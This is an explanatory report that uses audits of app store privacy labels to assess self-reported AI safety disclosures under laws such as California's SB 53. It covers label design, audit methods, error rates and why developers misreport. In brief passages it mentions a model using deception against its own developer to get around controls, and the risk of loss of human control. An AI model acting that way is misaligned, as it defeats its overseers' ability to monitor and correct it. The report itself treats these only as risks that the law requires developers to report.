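# Lessons from app store privacy labels for self-reported AI safety disclosures

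## What app privacy labels and AI safety disclosures are

An app privacy label is a short, standard summary of what an app does with its users' data. It appears on the app's page in an app store, so people can read it before installing the app. Apple introduced its version, "App Privacy", in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022 with the "Data safety" section of its Play store. In both stores, the app's developer writes the label. The labels are modeled on the nutrition tables on food packets, and Apple calls its own "Privacy Nutrition Labels".

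An AI safety disclosure is a developer's published account of an AI model's risks, test results, safeguards or incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies began publishing these accounts voluntarily, and since January 2026 California law has required developers of the most powerful models to publish them. A privacy label fits on a phone screen, while an AI safety disclosure can run to hundreds of pages. Both are self-reported, meaning that the company that makes the product also describes it, and no outsider has to check the description before the company publishes it.

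Researchers have had years to compare privacy labels with the apps they describe, and decades to study the labels on food and appliances. AI safety disclosures are newer, fewer and harder to test, so some of the best evidence on what to expect from them comes from these older labels. How far that evidence applies depends on how similar the disclosures are to the labels.

### From Apple's form to Apple's label

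A label starts as a questionnaire. *App privacy details on the App Store*, Apple's instructions to developers, lists the questions: which data leave the phone, for what purposes, whether the data are tied to the user's identity, and whether anyone uses them for tracking. The developer enters the answers in App Store Connect, the website for submitting apps, and the store displays them as a label. Apple requires the answers before it accepts a new app or an update. An app that its developer never updates can go without them, and its label then reads "No Details Provided". The developer must keep the answers accurate and can change them at any time without updating the app, which makes corrections easy. But the app can also change while the label stays the same.

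Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, a study of iPhone apps named after the testing tool they built for it, describe the label as having four layers:

1. Data usage, with four headings: Data Used to Track You; Data Linked to You, for data tied to the user's identity; Data Not Linked to You, for data that are not; and Data Not Collected.
2. Six purposes, which appear under every heading but the last: App Functionality, Product Personalization, Analytics, two kinds of advertising (other companies' and the developer's own, the latter together with marketing), and a remainder for anything else.
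3. Fourteen data types, such as Contact Info or Location.
4. Thirty-two data items within those types, such as Email Address or Precise Location.

Apple has since added two data types, Surroundings (scans of the user's room) and Body (hand and head movements). There are now 16 types and 35 items.

Suppose an app collects users' email addresses to log them in and to tailor what they see. The developer declares the item Email Address, which belongs to the type Contact Info, and ticks App Functionality and Product Personalization as the purposes. Since the address identifies an account, it goes under Data Linked to You. If the developer also sends the addresses to an advertising network, which uses them to find the same people in other companies' apps, that is tracking, and the address also goes under Data Used to Track You. The app's page shows a card for each heading, which users can tap for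 details.

For its privacy labels, Apple defines "collect" as sending data off the device in a way that lets the developer or its partners access it for longer than it takes to service the request in real time. Under this definition, a step counter that keeps its count on the phone collects nothing, and neither does an app that sends data to a server that answers the request and immediately discards the data. An app that takes a precise location but blurs it before storing it has to declare only Coarse Location. The label therefore doesn't list everything an app can access, and evidence that an app reads the address book is not enough to show that its label is false.

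The definition also puts part of the truth out of an outsider's sight. A researcher can watch data leave a phone; how long the server at the other end keeps them is another matter. The same goes for the heading under which an item appears. Apple's own Contacts and News apps both send a device identifier, as Xiao and colleagues point out, yet by their labels only News links it to the user's identity. Both labels may well be right, and from the phone nobody can tell, which is why the team left the top layer out of its tests. It is worth keeping apart, then, a discrepancy, meaning any difference between what a disclosure says and what an audit observes, and an actual breach of the rules. (An audit here is a check by someone other than the author of the disclosure, against evidence that the author did not choose.)

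A developer has to declare the data collected by third-party code in its app as well as by its own. Most apps contain third-party code, which is ready-made software from another company, such as an advertising or analytics kit. Apple gives the example of a login kit that reuses the data it gathers to target advertisements in other developers' apps. Even if the developer installed the kit only to get a login button, the app now tracks its users, and the developer has to disclose that tracking on the label.

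A developer may leave out data that a user knowingly enters, for example in an optional feedback form, but only if the collection is infrequent, unrelated to the app's main function and not used for advertising or tracking. Apple has separate exemptions for some regulated financial services and for health research approved by an ethics board.

### How Google's form differs

Google's form covers similar information but uses different terms. It lists 14 categories of data, 38 data types and seven purposes. The purposes include fraud prevention and account management, which have no separate heading in Apple's scheme. Apple sorts data by whether they are linked to a person or used for tracking, while Google distinguishes collection, in which the developer takes data off the device, from sharing, in which the data go to a third party. The developer also states whether users can decline the collection,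 whether the app encrypts data in transit, and how users can have data deleted.

Google's exemptions are broad, especially for sharing. A transfer to another company does not count as sharing if that company processes the data on the developer's behalf, if the user started the transfer and would expect it, if the app prominently disclosed it and obtained consent, if the law required it, or if the data are fully anonymous. For collection, Google exempts data that stay on the device, data that a server holds only in memory while it answers a request, and end-to-end encrypted data, which only the sender and recipient can read.

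Apple and Google define "precise location" differently, so two labels for the same app can differ without either being wrong. Apple counts a location as precise if it has at least the resolution of a latitude and longitude with three decimal places, which is roughly a hundred metres. Google counts it as precise if it falls within an area of less than three square kilometres. Coordinates with two decimal places mark out an area of little more than one square kilometre at most, so an honest developer would declare them as coarse in Apple's store and precise in Google's.

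Google Play also shows a list of permissions, which are the kinds of data or phone functions an app may ask to access. This list comes from technical information about the app, whereas the Data safety section is based on what the developer declares. Google warns users that the two may not match. The mismatch can be innocent, since an app can have access to the microphone without ever sending a recording anywhere.

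### Whose word it is

Both companies acknowledge that developers fill in the labels themselves. Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store*, a page for users, describes the information as "self-reported by the developer". In the first weeks, the fine print on the labels also read "this information has not been verified by Apple", as quoted in MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels*. Apple told reporters at the time that it runs "routine and ongoing audits" and works with developers to correct mistakes. It had also defended self-reporting to Digital Trends, saying that it had worked well for apps' age ratings. Google lets developers advertise that an independent firm has reviewed their app's security, but Google says this review does not verify the Data safety section.

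In the first measurements, the honour system worked poorly. Xiao and colleagues found discrepancies in about two thirds of the apps they ran in full.

### What AI developers publish

AI developers have no common form. Four kinds of document do most of the work.

A model card briefly describes a trained model's purpose, performance and limitations. A system card is a longer document that a developer publishes with a major model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call this longer document a model card too. A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and reducing serious risks across its models. It usually includes thresholds, committing the company to certain precautions if a model turns out to be able to do a certain dangerous thing. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong.

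A company makes safety promises in its framework, and a reader would look in the system card to see whether it kept them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, shows how this should work. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company undertakes to assess each new model for four dangers: offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the system. The company assigns the model a tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier has its own precautions. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, complains that the system cards since May contain no such tiers. OpenAI says it is confident it complies with the law.

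### What SB 53 requires

The law is SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It is the milder successor to SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

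California's SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*), applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", one that takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million a year. The act covers only catastrophic risks, where a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or leaks private conversations can do considerable harm without meeting this definition.

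A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the precautions, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from the company's own internal use of its models. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the act does not specify what that approach should be. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini.

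Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model or substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers need to include only basic product information: the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions, a website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing all this information meets the requirement. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

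SB 53 requires some reports that the public never sees. Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models used inside the company. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, though from January 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents. Companies must publish a transparency report only when they give outsiders access to a model, so a model used only internally gets none.

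The act is meant to produce evidence for later laws as much as to warn people. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the act from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a bargain in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims.

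### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and demand the same two public documents, a framework and a report with each model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets the three statutes side by side. The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
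|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | none | every two years | every year |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year |

The last row matters most for self-reporting. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company, show it the unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of its findings. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but that it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. California does not require developers to submit to audits (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), but Newsom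 proposed mandatory third-party oversight on November 18, 2026 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). A small provision in Illinois also requires large developers to issue their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which brings the reports closer to a label and should at least make them easier to compare.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a sensible argument for starting with disclosure, but it doesn't establish whether the disclosures will be true.

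In the European Union, the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", companies that sign the code write a safety framework and a report on each model, and notify the authorities of serious incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the compute threshold for this class is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, so the European rules also cover smaller models. These documents are mainly for the EU's AI Office. Companies publish only summaries, and only where these would help to assess or reduce the risks.

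### What has to happen for a label to work

A published label can protect people only if, among other things, the developer knows the facts it has to report. An app developer may not know what data an advertising kit sends to the kit's maker, and an AI developer may not know what its model can do until an evaluation, a test of the model's abilities or behaviour, reveals it. SB 53 requires developers to report, among other incidents, a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls, which the developer may not notice because it is the one being deceived.

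The maker must then report truthfully what it knows. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, punishable by a fine, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition therefore addresses lying and carelessness but does little about honest ignorance.

Next, a reader has to notice the disclosure and understand it. When Apple's labels appeared, a reviewer at Digital Trends welcomed them but predicted that most people would skip them. A system card is much harder to read than a label, and probably few people would work through one before opening a chatbot.

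After that, somebody has to act on the disclosure. The reader might pick a different product, or the maker might change the product to avoid disclosing something embarrassing. In the food industry this is called reformulation, where a company removes an ingredient because the label would otherwise show it. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois statute to securities law because the state doesn't judge which models are good or bad and leaves that to the public and others. For AI, those others may matter more than the public. If legislators are the intended readers, as Singer and colleagues suggest, a disclosure could be effective even if no customer sees it.

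Finally, someone has to be able to check the disclosure. Brookings' *Transparency is essential*, on the regulation of social media, notes that disclosure requirements "are not self-enforcing". App labels are easier to check than system cards, because anyone with a phone and the right software can record much of what an app sends out, while most of the evidence behind a system card is held by the company that wrote it. A maker that expects an audit also has a reason to find out the facts and report them honestly.

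Of any AI safety disclosure, then, one can ask:

1. Would it be accurate?
2. Would it change what people choose, or what developers build?
3. How could anyone verify it?

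## How audits compare a privacy label with what the app does

In January 2021, about six weeks after Apple introduced its privacy labels, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post compared the labels of about two dozen iPhone apps with the data the apps sent over the network. He judged more than a dozen of the labels misleading or false. Fowler chose the apps himself, so his results can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole store. University teams have since run similar audits on thousands of apps, and their headline figures for faulty labels range from 16% to 81%. The range reflects differences in how the audits run an app and what they count as an error, so anyone using these figures to judge the labels' accuracy has to consider both.

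### From a running app to a list of data

The iPhone audit by Xiao and colleagues is the most complete, and other teams follow similar steps. Apps normally encrypt their traffic so that nobody between the phone and the server can read it. The team therefore used jailbroken iPhones, which have Apple's restrictions removed, and sent the traffic through a computer that could decrypt and record it.

Most apps send more data once somebody uses them. Lalaine, the team's tool, therefore includes a program that finds the buttons and text fields on the screen, then taps and types its way through the app for three minutes. Four phones running in parallel tested about 600 apps a day. During each test, another component recorded each time the app requested something from the operating system that was on Apple's list of data items, and what the system returned.

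A request of this kind proves only that the app had access to the data, and Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone. Lalaine therefore searched the traffic for the value the system had returned. When the TED app requested the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps, the system returned a 36-character string. The same string appeared in the traffic, so Lalaine recorded that TED collects a Device ID. For data that users type in or that the app creates itself, the system returns no value to search for, so Lalaine compiled a list of 197 field names that indicate the type of data. A field called "blood_type", for instance, counts as Health.

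Auditors can also plant data that they will recognise. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) planted 18 pieces of data on their iPhone, using random strings wherever they could enter the value by hand. A random string is very unlikely to appear in an app's traffic by chance. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, a 2024 audit of Android apps by Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, also searched for altered forms of the planted values, because apps often encode an email address or convert it into a fixed-length code before sending it. All of these searches miss the data if an app adds its own layer of encryption.

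Developers must state on Apple's label why an app collects data, but the traffic does not show the purpose. An app might send a location to a server to draw a map or to choose an advertisement. To infer the purpose, Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from sorted examples, on 2,958 pieces of traffic from 259 apps by Apple and other well-known companies. It used clues such as who owned the receiving server, which company's code had requested the data, and what else the message contained. If advertising code requests the location and an advertising company receives it, the purpose is probably Third-Party Advertising. Four annotators had sorted the examples by matching them to the purposes on those apps' own labels, so the method relies partly on big companies' labels being right.

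The team checked 1,000 of the classifier's decisions by hand and found that 94.3% were correct. The classifier was worst at distinguishing Product Personalization from App Functionality, since in both cases the data usually go to the developer's own server. For example, an app for finding house-sitters sent the user's location so it could list nearby sitters. The annotators labeled this personalization and the classifier labeled it functionality, but an honest developer could plausibly choose either.

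### Three kinds of error

At this point the auditor has two lists in the same format. Xiao and colleagues write a label as a set of pairs (*d*, *q*), where *d* is a data item and *q* a purpose for which the developer declares it. Each observed data flow is a pair of the same kind. For every item in the traffic, they collect the label's entries for that item, or for a broader or narrower term covering it, and compare the purposes. Let *L* be the set of purposes on the label for an item, and *F* the set of purposes observed in the traffic. There are three ways to fail:

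- Neglect disclosure: the label has no entry for the item at all, so *L* = ∅.
- Contrary disclosure: *L* ⊄ *F* and *F* ⊄ *L*. The label gives a purpose that the auditor did not observe, and the auditor observed a purpose that the label lacks.
- Inadequate disclosure: *L* ≠ ∅ and *L* ⊊ *F*. Every declared purpose is correct, but at least one is missing.

Take an invented hiking app, Ridgeline, which shows walkers where they are on a map and pays its way with advertisements. An audit of it might come out like this:

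| Data item | Purposes on the label (*L*) | Purposes observed (*F*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ID | none | Analytics | neglect |
| Device ID | App Functionality | Third-Party Advertising | contrary |
| Precise Location | App Functionality | App Functionality, Third-Party Advertising | inadequate |
| Email Address | App Functionality, Developer's Advertising or Marketing | App Functionality | no error |

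Ridgeline's developer forgot to declare the user ID, which an analytics kit sends to the kit's maker. The developer declared the device ID as something the app needs in order to work, but the traffic shows it going to an advertising network. The app uses location to show the walker's position on the map, as declared, but the advertising network receives it too.

For the email address, the developer declared more than the audit found, which the model does not count as an error. This is sensible, because three minutes of tapping can't prove that a company never sends its users marketing emails. But it also means that this kind of audit can't detect developers who tick every box to be safe. Some developers do seem to do this. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1.1 million Android apps, reports signs of both under- and over-reporting.

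An audit that covers only part of an app's behavior can also misclassify an error. Suppose Ridgeline does use the device ID to keep walkers logged in, but the tool never reached the login screen. The audit would then report contrary disclosure when the true error is inadequate disclosure. The app fails either way because the developer left out the advertising, so the split between the two kinds of error is less certain than the total number of errors.

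Xiao and colleagues found at least one error in the labels of 3,423 of the 5,102 apps they tested in full, or 67%. The most common error was neglect, where the developer left a data item off the label. It affected 3,281 apps and 11,726 data items. Contrary disclosure, where the label gave the wrong purposes for an item, affected 1,628 apps and 2,935 items. Inadequate disclosure, where the label gave only some of the purposes, affected 677 apps and 1,347 items. Many apps had more than one kind of error.

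Developers most often left out diagnostic data, such as the phone's model, screen size and system version. These details are often harmless, but enough of them together can single out one phone among many. Developers also often left out user IDs, device IDs and locations. When they gave a wrong purpose, it was usually App Functionality, and in 347 apps they listed this when the real purpose was advertising. A shopping app called CloudMall declared only diagnostic data, for analytics, but the team saw it send advertising identifiers to one marketing company, and user IDs and email addresses to Google Analytics.

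Audits can count the omissions in a privacy label because Apple fixed the list of data types and purposes in advance, which lets a program find a missing entry. System cards have no fixed list, so an auditor would have to decide what the developer should have reported before counting what was left out.

### How much the tool misses

To test Lalaine, the team picked 100 apps at random and had four students use them by hand until they thought they had seen every screen. The students managed this for 81 apps. They found 122 undeclared or wrongly declared pairs of data item and purpose in 64 apps. Lalaine flagged 75 pairs in 49 apps.

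The team estimated that about 89% of the discrepancies the tool flagged were real, and that it caught about 61% of all real discrepancies. Its automatic tapping triggered less than half of the system requests that the students did. Many apps also required an account, and 27 required a confirmation code by email or telephone, which stopped the program. With the same apps and labels, the students' more thorough manual search found a faulty label in 79% of the apps, while three minutes of automatic tapping flagged 60%.

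### Why the rates run from 16% to 81%

An audit's results also depend on which apps it selects. Xiao and colleagues had downloaded 366,685 apps, far too many to run, so they chose their sample from two groups: apps whose code requests data on Apple's list, and apps whose label disagrees with their privacy policy. This method is good for finding errors but poor for estimating how common they are across the store. The first group held 161,262 apps, or 44% of the collection. If two thirds of those had faulty labels and all the other apps' labels were correct, the rate for the whole collection would be about 30%. The true figure is presumably higher, since some of the other apps must have errors and the tool misses many, but nobody has measured it. Another 1,230 apps in the sample crashed or would not run under inspection, and their labels could be better or worse than the rest.

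Koch and colleagues took the 100 most popular apps in each of 22 categories in the German app store, which left 1,687 after removing duplicates. They granted each app the permissions it might request, opened it, and left it untouched for one minute. In that time, 276 apps sent data missing from their labels. That is 16% of all the apps tested, but 641 had no label yet. Among the roughly one thousand with a label, the share was about 27%.

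This result is a lower bound, as the team stresses. An untouched app may be waiting for a login or a tap on "OK" before it sends data, and only five of the 18 planted items appeared in the traffic. The most common by far was the operating system version, which is about the least sensitive thing an app could fail to declare. It is more telling that 70 apps tried to send the advertising identifier without declaring that they collected identifiers for tracking. The phone gave them only zeros because nobody had consented to tracking, but an app has little reason to request that identifier except to track people.

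*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022), a study of iPhone apps in the British store, reports that 80.2% of apps claiming to collect no data contained at least one tracker library, a piece of third-party code that the researchers class as a tracking tool. This is the figure most likely to mislead, because only 22.2% of the 1,685 apps studied made that claim. About 300 apps, or 18% of the sample, both made the claim and contained a tracker library. Among the apps whose developers declared some data collection, 93.1% also contained tracker libraries, but the researchers did not test those labels item by item.

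A library in an app's code is also weaker evidence than data in its traffic, since an app can contain code that it never runs. The most common "tracker" on the list was Apple's own SKAdNetwork, which was designed to protect privacy while telling advertisers whether their ads led to installations. In a stronger result from the same study, 68.6% of the apps that claimed to collect nothing contacted a known tracking company's server within 30 seconds of first opening, before anyone had touched the screen. That contact reveals at least the phone's internet address. Whether it counts as collection under Apple's definition depends on what the tracking company keeps.

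Arkalakis and colleagues found the highest error rate and used the broadest definition of an error. They first tested 4,986 popular free Android apps in September 2022 and tested them again three times in 2023, when about 4,000 were still available. In each of the 2023 rounds, around 81% of the apps had at least one of two kinds of discrepancy. In the last round, 69% had accessed some kind of data without declaring that they collected it, and 44% had sent data without declaring that they shared it.

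The problem with the 69% figure is that the team counted any undeclared access to data, even if the data never left the phone. They monitored the functions an app uses to get data from the phone and recorded a discrepancy whenever an app called one without the matching entry in its label. A weather app that reads the location, works out the nearest town on the phone and sends nothing would fail this test even though it follows Google's rules.

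The 44% figure comes from actual traffic, but it also uses a broader definition of sharing than Google's. The team cites Skype as an example because its developer declared data as collected but not shared, although the app sent the data over the network. Google doesn't count sending data to the developer's own server, or to a company that only processes the data for the developer, as sharing. Most of the undeclared data went to servers in categories such as "Internet Services" and "Content Server", which could well be rented storage.

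The authors know this, but they argue that Google's exemptions are loopholes, that users would want to know about these transfers, and that an audit should therefore ignore the exemptions. That is a reasonable position on what labels should contain, but it makes the 81% a measure of how much the labels leave out, and a poor measure of how many developers broke the rules. The authors did closely examine the exemption for transfers the user has agreed to. In the last round, 79% of the apps with discrepancies never showed a consent dialogue, so this exemption can't cover them.

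The team also tested Google's own apps. Of the 99 that ran, 47 had discrepancies, none of which came from third-party code. Google may have filled in its own form carelessly, but it seems at least as likely that it knows the exemptions well and uses them. In that case, the result is as much evidence of a problem with the audit's standard as with the labels.

| Audit | Apps behind the figure | How the team ran them | What counted as an error | Rate |
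|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 iPhone apps, mostly ones that request sensitive data | automatic tapping, 3 minutes | sending data for an undeclared purpose, or without declaring them at all | 67% |
| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 popular iPhone apps | untouched, 1 minute | sending undeclared planted data | 16% (27% of those with a label) |
| Kollnig and colleagues | about 370 iPhone apps claiming to collect nothing | code inspection; untouched, 30 seconds | containing a tracker library; contacting a tracking company | 80.2%; 68.6% |
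| Arkalakis and colleagues | about 4,000 popular free Android apps | automatic tapping, 5 minutes | accessing or sending undeclared data, whether or not Google exempts it | 81% |

None of these figures measures the share of false labels in a whole store. Among popular iPhone apps that have a label, a safe minimum is that about a quarter of the labels are false. Among apps that handle sensitive data, two thirds is a fair estimate. The Android figure is harder to use because nobody knows how much of it would remain under Google's own definitions.

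The iPhone results date from the labels' first year and a half, and Arkalakis and colleagues saw little sign of later improvement on Android. Between March and June 2023, 81 apps corrected their discrepancies, 72 apps that had none acquired some, and 3,282 stayed as they were.

More recently, Aljedaani (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Google Play Data Safety Disclosures*, inspected the code of 41 Android games without running them. The labels agreed with the code on device IDs in 87.8% of the games, but disagreed on location in 56.1%. Games for children did no better or worse than the others. The sample is too small to settle much, and, as already mentioned, some of the inspected code may never run. Still, the results suggest that a single accuracy rate for a whole label can hide large differences between kinds of data, since the same developers can report one kind reliably and another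 poorly.

Individual cases are sometimes more informative than the failure rate. In a check of 15 Android apps, *Helping Code Reviewer Prioritize* (2023) reports that the chat app Kik sent location data off the phone and the travel app Omio sent national ID numbers, though neither app's label declared this. A customer would probably care more about an undeclared ID number than about undeclared screen sizes, but in most of these audits an app fails if it has even one undeclared item of any kind.

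### What happens on the server

None of these audits covers what happens to data after it leaves the phone. Apple doesn't count data as collected if the server discards it at once, so a developer whose app sends a user's location without declaring it can always reply that the server used it once and discarded it. Koch and colleagues concede this and call it a loophole of "plausible deniability", though they consider transmission a strong sign that the company goes on to use the data.

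The blind spot can also hide a false label. Suppose a developer declares that it collects email addresses for App Functionality, uses them for logins, and then sells the list. The app's traffic would look the same as an honest developer's. An audit can therefore catch an omission, but a clean result doesn't show that the label is true.

Companies can also hide evidence from auditors. Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps that sent details of the phone to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Umeng's server sent back an identifier that the apps shared, which would allow tracking across apps. Apple forbids developers to identify a phone in this way. The researchers told Apple in November 2021, and Apple promised to investigate. In February 2022, some of the apps were still doing it. Others were contacting a new Umeng address and exchanging messages of about the same size as before,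 but with an extra layer of encryption that kept the researchers from reading them. The researchers suspect that these apps were continuing the practice.

### Comparing a label with a privacy policy

Because running apps is slow, some researchers have instead compared labels with privacy policies, the long legal texts on how companies handle data. Policies are much easier to get, since both stores require developers to publish one. If the policy describes collecting contacts and the label omits them, at least one of the two is wrong.

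Ali, Balash and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty is the Best Policy*, compared privacy labels with privacy policies for 474,669 iPhone apps, nearly a hundred times as many as Lalaine ran. They trained a language model on policies annotated by law students, then used it to classify each passage of a policy by what data it covers, what the data are used for, and whether they identify the user. They then translated the results into Apple's categories. For example, a passage about collecting identifiable contact details for the company's own advertising becomes Contact Info, under Data Linked to You, with the purpose Developer's Advertising or Marketing.

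For some 228,000 apps, the policy described collecting data linked to the user and the label did not. The paper's headline result is that 97% of the apps labelled Data Not Collected have a policy indicating otherwise. By the counts in the paper's own table, 131,310 of those 172,924 apps, or 76%, have a policy that describes collecting data linked to the user, and the model found a plain statement of no collection for only 4,359. About 75% of paid apps have a policy that describes collecting data linked to the user, but only 4% disclose this on their labels.

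But developers write the policy as well as the label, and it may not match what the app does. Policies tend to be broad because a company risks a lawsuit if it leaves something out, but very little if it lists something it never does. Ali and colleagues also estimate that 65% of the apps may use a template policy, which can describe collection that the app never carries out. The model was trained on policies older than today's privacy laws, and it reads one passage at a time, so it can miss a qualification three paragraphs later. The researchers say that neither the label nor the policy is a reliable record of what the app does, and that they can report only where the two differ.

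The same problem was central to a public dispute over Google's labels. In *See No Evil* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps, 20 free and 20 paid, with their privacy policies and terms of service. It found discrepancies in nearly 80% of the apps and graded them. Google replied that Mozilla had confused policies covering many of a company's products with labels describing a single app, and it called the grades arbitrary.

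Google's objection is reasonable for a company that has one policy for a website, a shop and five apps, because an accurate label for one of the apps will be shorter than the policy. The objection is much weaker for a developer with a single app and a policy written for it. Mozilla attributed the discrepancies partly to Google's exemptions, which let developers leave things out. Where that was the cause, the labels were uninformative but permitted, rather than false. Nobody can tell from the labels and policies alone how many of the discrepancies came from false labels, and neither Mozilla nor Google ran the apps to find out.

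Comparing an app's labels across stores raises a similar difficulty. Arkalakis and colleagues cite a study of 822 apps available in both stores, in which only 3.2% had consistent labels. At least one label must be wrong in many of the inconsistent pairs, but two honest labels can also differ because the stores use different definitions. The easiest check is to look for contradictions within a single label. Koch and colleagues found 713 apps whose developers declared that they collected a device ID "not linked" to the user, and 91 that made the same claim about telephone numbers, which the team considers impossible.

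Comparing an app's label with its privacy policy helps auditors decide which apps to investigate. A store could do this for every new app with almost no effort and ask the developer to explain any mismatch, as Ali and colleagues propose. But a match is only weak evidence that the label is accurate. Many of the apps that Xiao and colleagues ran had labels and policies that fully agreed, yet their traffic contained data that neither disclosed.

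## Why developers fill in privacy labels wrongly

An audit can show that a label doesn't match an app's behavior, but rarely why. A developer who leaves the advertising identifier off the label may not know that the app sends it, may have misunderstood the question, or may not want users to find out. The traffic looks the same in each case. Anyone designing disclosure rules for apps or AI models needs to know which explanation is most common, because clearer instructions only help if developers are confused rather than dishonest.

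Some researchers asked developers how they fill in privacy labels, and mostly heard about confusion. Others worked out what developers earn from the data they fail to declare, and were more inclined to suspect deliberate misreporting.

### Code the developer did not write

A developer has to declare what third-party code collects, but usually receives that code as a finished package and can't easily see what it sends. Many suppliers publish a page telling developers which boxes to tick, so developers naturally turn to that advice. Xiao and colleagues looked for such pages for the 30 third-party kits that appeared most often in their iPhone apps. They found 18 and compared each with the data they had observed the kit sending. The advice was faulty in 14 cases: incorrect in nine, incomplete in four and too vague to follow in one.

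The analytics company Flurry, for example, advised developers to declare the device ID, product interactions and other usage data. It didn't mention location, but Xiao and colleagues saw its kit collect precise locations from 76 apps. A developer who followed Flurry's advice exactly would have published a false label. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, told developers that its kit collected only coarse locations, but the kit sent exact GPS coordinates. The researchers suspect that AppsFlyer had misunderstood Apple's definition. Facebook wrote that it "may receive and process" certain data, which doesn't tell developers whether to declare it. Of 908 apps containing Facebook's kit, 694 did not declare what it collected.

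Third parties received 97% of the undeclared data from the games the team tested and 81% from the education apps. Some app owners know even less about what their apps collect, because they buy the whole app from a company that assembles apps automatically and may fill in the label too. Xiao and colleagues traced 133 apps with faulty labels to nine such companies. One of them, Appy Pie, had built 15 of these apps, all labeled Data Not Collected. One of the 15, an app for a beauty clinic, sent its users' precise locations to Appy Pie's own server.

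OneSignal, a kit for sending notifications, was found in 250 apps with faulty labels. Developers have less excuse for not knowing what data it receives, because it receives personal details only if they write a line of code to pass them on. The developer of an app for a trade union sent it members' social security numbers this way but left them off the label. Whoever wrote that line knew about the transfer, though the person who filled in the form may not have.

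Developers often name third-party code as their main difficulty. In *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig (2026) surveyed 41 Android developers and read 172 online discussions about Google's form, involving another 642 developers. Third-party code was the subject of 65 discussions, or 38%, and developers asked most often about AdMob and Firebase, both owned by Google. One respondent had an app rejected because he hadn't declared that Google Maps collects the user's location.

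Developers could often find out more about what their apps send than they do. For *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance* (2025), Alomar, Reardon and colleagues surveyed 53 developers of children's Android apps. Sixty percent did not use traffic analysis to check what their app sends before submitting the label, and 45% trusted that third-party code would not cause privacy problems.

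### Misreading the form

Even a developer who knows what data an app sends can fill in the form wrongly. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 iPhone developers complete a replica of Apple's form for their own apps, then interviewed them to find where their answers did not match what the apps did. The recruitment notices did not mention privacy, so the study should not have attracted only people enthusiastic about it. Many of the 12 liked the idea of the labels and were willing to disclose what they collected, but they still made mistakes.

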